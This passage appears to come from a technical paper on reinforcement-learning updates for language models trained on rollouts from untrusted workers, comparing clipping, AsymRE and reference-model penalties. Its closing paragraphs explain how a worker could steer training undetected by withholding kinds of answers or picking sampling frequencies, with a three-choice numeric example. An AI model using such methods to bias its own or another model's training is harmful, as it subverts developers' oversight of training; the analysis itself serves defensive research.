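Yao and colleagues tested the methods in the third, fourth and fifth rows. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, removing the ratio as a weight made almost no difference as long as the clip remained, but training collapsed with the plain update and no clip. Dropping failures or favoring successes worked about as well as a clip with wide limits.

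AsymRE gives every answer a small extra advantage, which amounts to training the model to imitate the text. Yao and colleagues interpret this imitation as a way to keep the model near its older version, while Marek and Ryabinin treat it as drift and try to remove it. Imitation is useful if workers run a recent checkpoint, but it could be harmful if they run something else.

The last row comes from the analysis by Cao and colleagues. The trainer holds the reference model, so it can compute the penalty without the workers. The analysis's performance guarantee requires the training text to cover everything that any policy under consideration might write. If the trainer lowers the baseline by a constant, the text only has to cover what one good policy would write. A worker could undermine either condition by withholding certain kinds of answer.

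If training ignores the worker's probabilities, the worker also controls how often each kind of answer appears. In the three-choice example from Yao and colleagues, the worker chooses options with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 at rates of 30%, 60% and 10%. The plain update pushes the second option up by 0.132 and the best one by only 0.042, so the model settles on the second. A worker could choose those frequencies on purpose while submitting only genuine tokens and rewards.
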